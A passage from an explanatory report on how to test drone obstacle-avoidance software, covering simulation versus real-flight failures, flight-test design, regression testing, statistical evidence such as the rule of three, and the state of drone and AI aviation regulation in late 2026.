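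Shrinah and colleagues also checked their own tool under the rules of three editions, averaging three re-runs. The table compares the share of tests that were still critical with the next-best tool's share.

| Rules | Shrinah and colleagues' tool | Next-best tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53 of 60 | 19 of 24 (TAIiST) |
| 2025 | 58 of 60 | 40 of 60 (PALM) |
| 2026 | 58 of 60 (same tests as 2025) | 43 of 56 (Intelligent-UAV-Gen) |

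From 2025, each tool could choose which 20 tests per route to submit for checking, which favours tools that rank their own results well. The three researchers also had the earlier results and scoring rules when they tested their tool. The tool's high repeatability came with less varied flight paths, which ranked third or fourth out of four for diversity under the 2026 rules.

Interest in the competition has been modest. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) reports only two entrants besides the baseline. The competitions also provide little evidence about the effects of light. The 2024 organisers planned to add wind and lighting, but the 2026 call from ICST, a software-testing conference that now runs the competition jointly with SBFT, still limits tools to changing the size and placement of objects.

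A search for lighting failures would have to vary the sun, the shadows and the surface textures. It would also need a different score, because a drone can pass a wall at a safe distance by luck even if its software never detected the wall. The search could instead look for the smallest margin, defined as the distance at which the wall first appears in the map minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, the example drone needs 13 m to stop. If the wall appears in the map at 15 m, the margin is 2 m, and if glare delays its appearance until the drone is 11 m away, the margin is −2 m.

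### How many simulated failures recur in real flight

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested for faults in flight-mode logic, not in perception. The researchers ran 11,160 simulated flights of Drone Response, a research system for search and rescue. Their program, SaFUZZ, sent commands such as "land" or "hand over to the pilot" at awkward moments, and some tests added disturbances such as GPS noise. SaFUZZ marked 77 flights as failures, which the researchers grouped into 11 cases. Three of these were false alarms caused by errors in the rules for judging a flight.

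The researchers tried six of the remaining cases on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone ignored a command to land and flew on to its next waypoint. In another, it switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The two cases that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, and the simulator apparently modelled geofences badly. The researchers left out one case because they couldn't control GPS reception outdoors and another because flying it might have caused a crash.

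Four out of six is too small a sample to give a general rate, and the result may not carry over to perception. Mode faults depend on software that is identical in the simulator and the drone, but whether a perception error recurs on a real drone depends on how closely the simulated image matches a real one. Some landing-marker errors found in simulation also recurred in GARL's real-drone tests, but the researchers chose which errors to try and did not report a rate.

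Some faults occur only in real flight. *HIFuzz* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group as SaFUZZ, describes a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in the simulator. But field tests alone are not enough. *DroneReqValidator* (2023), which presents a program that generates simulated environments and checks flights against safety limits, notes that testing in thousands of real settings would be impractical. In the 18 months that Chambers and colleagues examined, Drone Response's developers made hundreds of real flights and found only one of the seven mode faults that SaFUZZ later identified.

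A developer can measure the gap between simulated and real perception by flying the same approach in the simulator and outdoors. Suppose the software detects a wall at 18 m on average in the simulator and at 14 m outdoors. If the drone needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s, its margin falls from 5 m to 1 m. With the same 4 m loss, a drone that stops 3 m short of the wall in simulation could hit it outdoors. The comparison should include several kinds of light, because a simulator may be accurate at noon but wrong towards sunset.

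Listing what each simulator can reproduce also helps testers choose between them. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes a structured description of each simulator's features, which testers could match to the needs of each test. For example, a simulator without lens flare can't provide evidence about glare.

### Running the drone's own computer

In a software-in-the-loop test, the flight software runs on an ordinary computer connected to the simulator. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs on the drone's own electronics, while the simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the commands. Khatiri and colleagues note that PX4 supports both kinds of simulation.

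The second kind reveals errors in timing. The drone's computer is slower, heats up and shares its time between tasks. If this adds 0.2 s to the delay, a drone at 10 m/s flies another 2 m before it brakes. Such a test showed that the benefit of Borne and colleagues' tracking software in simulation disappeared on a real onboard computer.

Simulated images still bypass the camera's lens and sensor. Pointing the camera at a screen that shows the images tests both, along with focus and exposure control. But a screen is far dimmer than the sun, so it can't test flare or saturation realistically. A stereo camera will also measure the distance to the flat screen instead of the distances in the simulated scene.

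### Designing flight tests

Flight tests should start where an error does the least harm. First, a person can carry the drone along the route, with its propellers removed and its software running, to check whether shadows produce false obstacles. The drone then flies slowly towards soft obstacles. The team raises the speed only after the drone has passed every test at the lower speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy of a collision.

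Foam panels, cardboard tubes and thin branches on breakaway mounts are suitable soft obstacles. They should resemble the real objects to every sensor in use. Stereo matching may work better on a foam wall with a printed brick pattern than on a plain plaster wall, and radar may hardly detect the foam.

To test different sun angles, the team can fly the same eastbound line in the morning, with the low sun ahead of the camera, and in the evening, with the sun behind it. The background stays the same. Several passes in each condition show whether an error recurs. Mixing fast and slow passes within each session keeps a falling battery or rising wind from affecting only one speed.

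A planned occlusion needs a screen of known width and a walker who keeps a steady pace. If the screen is *w* wide, the drone hovers at a distance *s* in front of it, and the walker passes a distance *b* behind it, the hidden part of the path is

L = w·(s + b)/s

If a screen is 3 m wide, with a drone 20 m in front of it and a walker 5 m behind it, the screen hides 3.75 m of the walker's path. At 1.5 m/s, the walker disappears for 2.5 s. In some passes, the walker should stop or turn around behind the screen, or a second person in similar clothes should come out first.

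The team also needs a position measurement that doesn't depend on the software under test. If visual-inertial odometry drifts by a metre, the drone will fly a metre off course while its own log shows it on the planned path. Outdoors, a satellite receiver corrected by a nearby base station can be accurate to a few centimetres, although trees and buildings reduce that accuracy. Indoors, cameras around the test area can measure the drone's position. Whichever system is used, its clock has to be synchronised with the drone's, as in an investigation after a flight.

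Chambers and colleagues used a crew of two. One person watched the drone's internal state on a screen and announced when it reached the condition for the test. The other watched the aircraft, gave the planned command and was ready to take over.

### When to stop a test

A pilot is a weak safeguard in a braking test. At 5 m/s, with the usual delay and braking, the software has to respond 4 m before the obstacle. A pilot who needs one second to react has to decide at 9 m, one second before anyone can tell whether the software will brake. The team therefore needs soft obstacles, a lower speed, or a separate system that stops the drone using the independent position measurement.

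The test team should write down its stopping rules before the first flight. It might end a pass when the drone leaves a marked corridor, and end the whole session after a collision or any unexplained movement. It should count a pass as a failure if the pilot takes over to avoid an obstacle, because leaving such passes out would make the drone look safer than it is.

The team must also decide which test runs are invalid. SaFUZZ classifies a test as invalid, rather than passed or failed, if the intended condition never occurred. If a cloud covers the sun during a glare test, the run is invalid even if the drone stops perfectly. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should make this decision from the light measurements alone.

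### Retesting after every change

A change that fixes one error can cause another. The fog-trained detector performed worse in clear air, and the software update that preceded the MK30 crashes of December 2024 produced false altitude readings. Changes outside the network matter too, since a new exposure limit alters every image and a heavier payload lengthens the braking distance. Repeating earlier tests after a change to check that they still pass is called regression testing.

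An overall score can improve even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose the old software passes 360 of 400 stored tests and the new version passes 370. The new version may have fixed 22 failures and introduced 12. If all 12 involve a low sun, the update could be dangerous for evening flights.

Computers can do most of this work. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* proposes simulated tests that run automatically during software development, with a record that links each result to the simulator settings and the requirement being checked. *HIFuzz* compares each flight log with that of an ideal mission and extracts warning signs such as free fall or an unusual flight time. If the simulations take too long, the developer can start with the tests most likely to fail. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes the SBFT workshop's separate contest on this problem for self-driving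 cars. This order gives an early warning of failures, but the developer still has to run every test before release.

Developers should add a permanent test after every incident. Chambers and colleagues turn unexpected behaviour in the simulator or the field into new test specifications. For a perception error, the developer can store the original recording, the correct output and the conditions. A replay stops being valid once the new software steers the drone differently, so the developer should also rebuild the scene in the simulator. The developer can then move the sun, change the drone's speed and replace objects such as trees to check whether an update fixed the general problem or only the recorded case.

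### Keeping test sites out of the training data

A network can score well on images that resemble its training data and still fail on others. A drone flying at 5 m/s and recording 30 images a second moves only 17 cm between images. If a developer randomly divides its video into training and test images, almost every test image has a near copy in the training set. Assigning each whole flight to either training or testing is better, but two flights over the same site still show the same trees, walls and paving. The developer should therefore reserve entire sites for testing.

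When data is split for training and testing, altered copies must stay in the same part as their originals. Levy Birkental and colleagues kept each video together with all its foggy versions. Their results also suggest how much familiar scenes can raise a detector's score. In one training run, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.698 on clips from the same videos as its training clips, but averaged 0.567 on separate videos. The separate videos may have been harder for other reasons, although the drones in them appeared slightly larger.

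Incident recordings can also leak into the training data. After a drone detects a false obstacle at a farm, the developer will naturally train the network on images from that farm. A correct result on the recorded incident then shows only that the network has learned that farm. The developer can use those images for training and test the correction at another farm with similar shadows.

Even a reserved site loses its value as a test if the developer keeps adjusting the software until it passes there. The developer can use some sites for routine development and keep at least one for the final test before a release. Once failures at that site have been used to change the software, the next release needs a new site for its final test.

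## How much evidence a safety claim needs

"The drone avoids obstacles 99% of the time" could mean that its detector finds the obstacle in 99% of images, that the drone avoids 99 of every 100 obstacles in its path, or that 99 of 100 flights end without a collision. Each claim needs different evidence. For collision avoidance, the most useful unit is the encounter, meaning one approach to an obstacle the drone would hit if it did not respond. An encounter is a success if the drone reports the obstacle early enough to avoid it.

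### From images to encounters

A drone whose detector has 90% recall per image might capture ten images of an obstacle before it has to brake. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten images is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the same shadow causes every miss, the chance is one in ten, even though recall per image is still 90%, because more images don't help.

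Real errors usually fall between these extremes. For example, a shadow might hide the obstacle for the whole encounter in 8% of encounters, while the detector misses 2.2% of images at random in the rest. Recall would still be about 90%, but the drone would miss the obstacle in all ten images in 8% of encounters. A network that halved the random misses would barely reduce that 8%.

A developer can check whether errors are independent by counting the missed images in each test encounter. With 500 encounters of ten images each, independent errors would leave about 174 encounters with no missed images and almost certainly none with all ten missed. If 440 encounters have no missed images and 40 have all ten missed, the errors share causes within an encounter.

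The later steps of the perception chain matter too. The map filter described earlier accepts an obstacle only after three detections in a row. Even if errors are independent, a detector with 90% recall fails to make three detections in a row within ten images in about one of every 190 encounters. A developer therefore has to test the whole chain, because recall per image does not predict how often the chain will miss an obstacle.

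The rate of false obstacles per image also needs to be converted to a number per flight. A 20-minute flight at 30 images a second produces 36,000 images, so a false detection in 0.1% of them means 36 per flight. The filter removes nearly all of these if they are scattered at random, but if one shadow causes all 36 in succession, they pass the filter and the drone brakes.

### The rule of three

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a failure is

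(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p·n)

If a system's failure rate per encounter is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters falls to 5% when *p·n* is about 3. This is the basis for the rule of three, which lets a tester who sees no failures in *n* encounters claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. No failures in 3,000 encounters therefore supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a run that long without failures would happen at most about one time in twenty.

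Each failure raises the number of encounters needed for the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Encounters needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The tester has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes the drone appear safer than it is. If the developer changes the software after a failure, earlier successes may no longer count as evidence.

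A collision rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters may still be far too high for a large fleet. Amazon flies nearly 6,000 delivery drones a day, according to WSVN. If every flight included one encounter, there would be about six collisions a day at this rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a collision, or 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A simulator can run that many, but the 95% confidence then applies only to the simulated drone and does not account for differences between the simulator and real flight.

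### Repeated passes over one site

The rule of three assumes that the encounters are independent. A hundred passes over one farm show the same trees and fences, often in similar light. If the software recognises those trees once, it will probably do so again, so the hundredth pass adds much less information than a pass over a new farm.

Statisticians use a similar correction for surveys that question several people in one household. It estimates how many independent encounters the test is worth:

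n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of encounters, *m* the number at each site, and *ρ* the similarity of results within a site. If *ρ* is 0, results at the same site are independent, and if it is 1, they are always the same. The table assumes a *ρ* of 0.2 and no failures.

| Sites | Passes per site | Total encounters | Equivalent independent encounters | Failure rate supported |
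|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,071 | below 1 in 357 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 | below 1 in 48 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a test without failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*. The tester has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests in which the software sometimes failed.

Testing at new sites can also reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. Amazon paused its drone deliveries from January to April 2025 over concerns that dust was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors. FLYING reports that the company discovered the problem after flying in the Arizona desert. More flights at a site without dust might never have revealed it.

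### What an average hides

Suppose a drone succeeds in 99.9% of encounters in ordinary light, which make up 95% of the total, and in 80% of those in low sun. Its average success rate is

0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.9%

In 10,000 encounters, this drone fails about 10 times in ordinary light and 100 times in low sun. Low-sun encounters are one twentieth of the total but cause about 91% of the failures. If the operator adds evening flights and low-sun encounters rise to 30% of the total, the average success rate drops to 93.9%, even though the drone and its software haven't changed.

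Developers therefore need to report results separately for each condition, with an interval that shows how uncertain each result is. The numbers below are invented, and the intervals come from a standard method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

| Light | Encounters | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sun | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
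| Low sun behind the drone | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Low sun ahead of the drone | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| All light conditions | 1,220 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.0% |

The bottom row looks reassuring only because the team flew mostly under a high sun. With low sun ahead, even the lower end of the interval for the failure rate is 6%. The developer can improve the software and test it again, or exclude flights towards a low sun from the operating conditions. The 200 successes with the sun behind the drone are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 2%, so they do not show that these flights are as safe as those under a high sun.

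Results also need to be broken down by type of obstacle. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority warns in *Avoiding Terrain and Obstacle Collisions* (2023) that some avoidance systems react only to objects below a certain size. Such a system might stop for a pole but not for a large brick wall.

Dividing the results this finely requires much more testing. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of eight conditions takes a total of 24,000 encounters without a failure. A developer can accept a weaker claim for a rare condition, but this means accepting a higher risk for the people near those flights. The developer should therefore state the condition and its failure rate in the claim, so that an operator who often flies in that condition can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

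### What the rules required in late 2026

Aviation regulators already expect more than high average performance from software on commercial aircraft. Engineers have to establish the limits of a machine-learning model and identify situations in which its confidence decreases, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The rules for small drones are less settled.

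The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. Under the paper, developers have to define the conditions in which a machine-learning component must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition also guides how developers select and prepare the training data.

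Developers then have to show that their data and tests cover the defined conditions. This evidence reveals more about the effects of light when the lighting conditions are defined precisely. If a developer lists only "daylight", good results at noon can hide failures in low sun. Listing low sun ahead of the camera as a separate condition would require the developer to provide evidence for that case.

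In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". EASA also classifies systems by how much a person is involved. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 software may operate with little or no human intervention. A drone that brakes by itself while a pilot watches would probably fall under Level 2, and a delivery drone that nobody supervises in real time under Level 3. The 2024 concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of that paper that adds Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

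EASA is also writing formal rules based on the 2024 concept paper, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The EU's AI Act will affect aircraft mainly through such sector rules (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

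In the United States, a person must keep the drone in sight, with limited exceptions, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA's planned Part 108 rule would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The proposal limits flights to 400 feet (122 m) above the ground and includes standards for aircraft and separation, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA sent the final rule to a White House office for review on 10 July 2026 without making its substance public, Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

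The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for assessing the risk of a planned drone operation. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, developed it, and EASA based its current European text on version 2.5, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The regulation is binding and requires a risk assessment for many medium-risk flights. SORA is one accepted way to do that assessment, and an operator can propose another.

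In SORA, "ground risk" is the danger to people below the drone, and "air risk" is the danger of a collision with a crewed aircraft. Neither term covers the danger of hitting a tree or wall. Obstacle avoidance can still matter to the assessment, because a drone that hits a wall may fall on someone, but SORA does not limit how often a drone may fail to detect a wall in each kind of light.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, covers encounters with crewed aircraft in its F3442 specification for detect-and-avoid systems. The specification uses risk ratios, which compare the danger with and without the system:

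risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system / chance without it

If 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters lead to a near collision without the system and 20 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.2. A second ratio compares how often the drone fails to keep a wider safe distance with and without the system. Both ratios are averages over a set of encounters, so a camera-based system that performs badly when facing the sun can still have a good ratio if few of the encounters include glare.

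SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The first issue applies only to networks that learned from labelled examples and no longer change in service, so it excludes steering software trained by trial and error.

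The draft also excludes functions above assurance level C, the middle of a five-level scale on which level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date has moved from June 2026 to the end of the year. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft.

The table summarises the position in early December 2026.

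| Text | Binding? | Ground obstacles or aircraft? | Evidence by lighting condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper (2024) | No | Either, if the system uses machine learning | Only as far as the developer's defined conditions distinguish light |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Not yet | General requirements, with rules for each area still to come | Not settled for drones |
| FAA Part 108 | Not yet | Separation is included; final obstacle requirements not public | Final text not public |
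| SORA | The regulation is; SORA is one accepted method | Risk to people on the ground and to crewed aircraft | No separate failure rates for obstacle detection |
| ASTM F3442 | Only where a regulator requires it | Crewed aircraft | Not shown by an overall risk ratio |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | No, still a draft | Either, because it covers the development process | Depends on the requirements set for the system |

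A developer who complies with these texts may therefore have no separate failure rates for trees, walls or wires in low sun, so a customer who needs those rates has to ask for them.

### The dispute over flight records

After the cable strike near Detroit in November 2026, Amazon cited its flight record as evidence of safety, saying that incidents were extremely rare and that its drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year. FLYING reported in 2025 that two other operators, Zipline and Wing, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide.

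The FAA also uses flight records. Participants in the first phase of its BEYOND programme made more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond visual line of sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. The results helped inform Part 108. If none of those 48,000 flights had ended in a collision, the rule of three would support a claim that the collision rate was below 1 in 16,000 flights, provided the flights were independent.

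Operators can reasonably argue that harm matters more to the public than perception errors. The crane strikes and the two cable strikes caused no reported injuries. Good maps, route inspections and controlled emergency landings can keep harm low even if the cameras sometimes miss an obstacle. A flight record measures the combined effect of these safeguards in real conditions, which no test of the perception software can do.

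The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a US pilots' group, drew a different conclusion from the two drones that hit the same crane. In its response to the proposed Part 108, quoted by FLYING, it argued that the crashes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem" that must be examined and addressed. Probability gives this argument some support, because if each drone had an independent 1% chance of failing to avoid the crane, both would fail only once in 10,000 such pairs of flights. A shared cause is therefore likely, but the flight data do not show what it was.

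Amazon told CNN that its internal review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, but it added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. This is consistent if Amazon relies mainly on people and maps to keep its routes clear of cranes. In that case, thousands of safe flights are evidence that the routes are usually clear, not that a drone would detect a crane.

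The dispute is partly about whether to count failures per flight or per encounter with an unmapped obstacle. A hypothetical fleet that makes a million flights and hits five obstacles has a strike rate of 1 in 200,000 flights, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1 in 95,000. If one flight in 1,000 meets an obstacle missing from its map, the fleet has had 1,000 such encounters and failed in 1 out of 200, with an upper bound of about 1 in 95. An operator who calls strikes extremely rare and a critic who says the drones handle unmapped obstacles poorly can therefore both be right.

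Accident reports also cannot show whether a safety claim is true, because they don't give an accident rate. The CAA found that reports of drones colliding with terrain, obstacles or people had increased fourfold since 2018, although most incidents in non-commercial flying went unreported. It attributed more than half of the reported collisions to human factors, so even a true collision rate would not measure perception alone.

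The CAA advises pilots not to fly where they would have to rely entirely on automatic systems to avoid a collision. A pilot filming in a park can follow this advice, but someone flying a delivery drone beyond visual line of sight often cannot, so they need stronger evidence that the automatic system works.

Operators could provide some of this evidence by publishing how many unmapped obstacles their drones met, broken down by obstacle type, light and software version. Automatic logs alone would overstate the drones' reliability, because they omit obstacles that a drone failed to detect but avoided by luck. People would also have to check images from a random sample of flights, including flights on which the software reported no obstacles.
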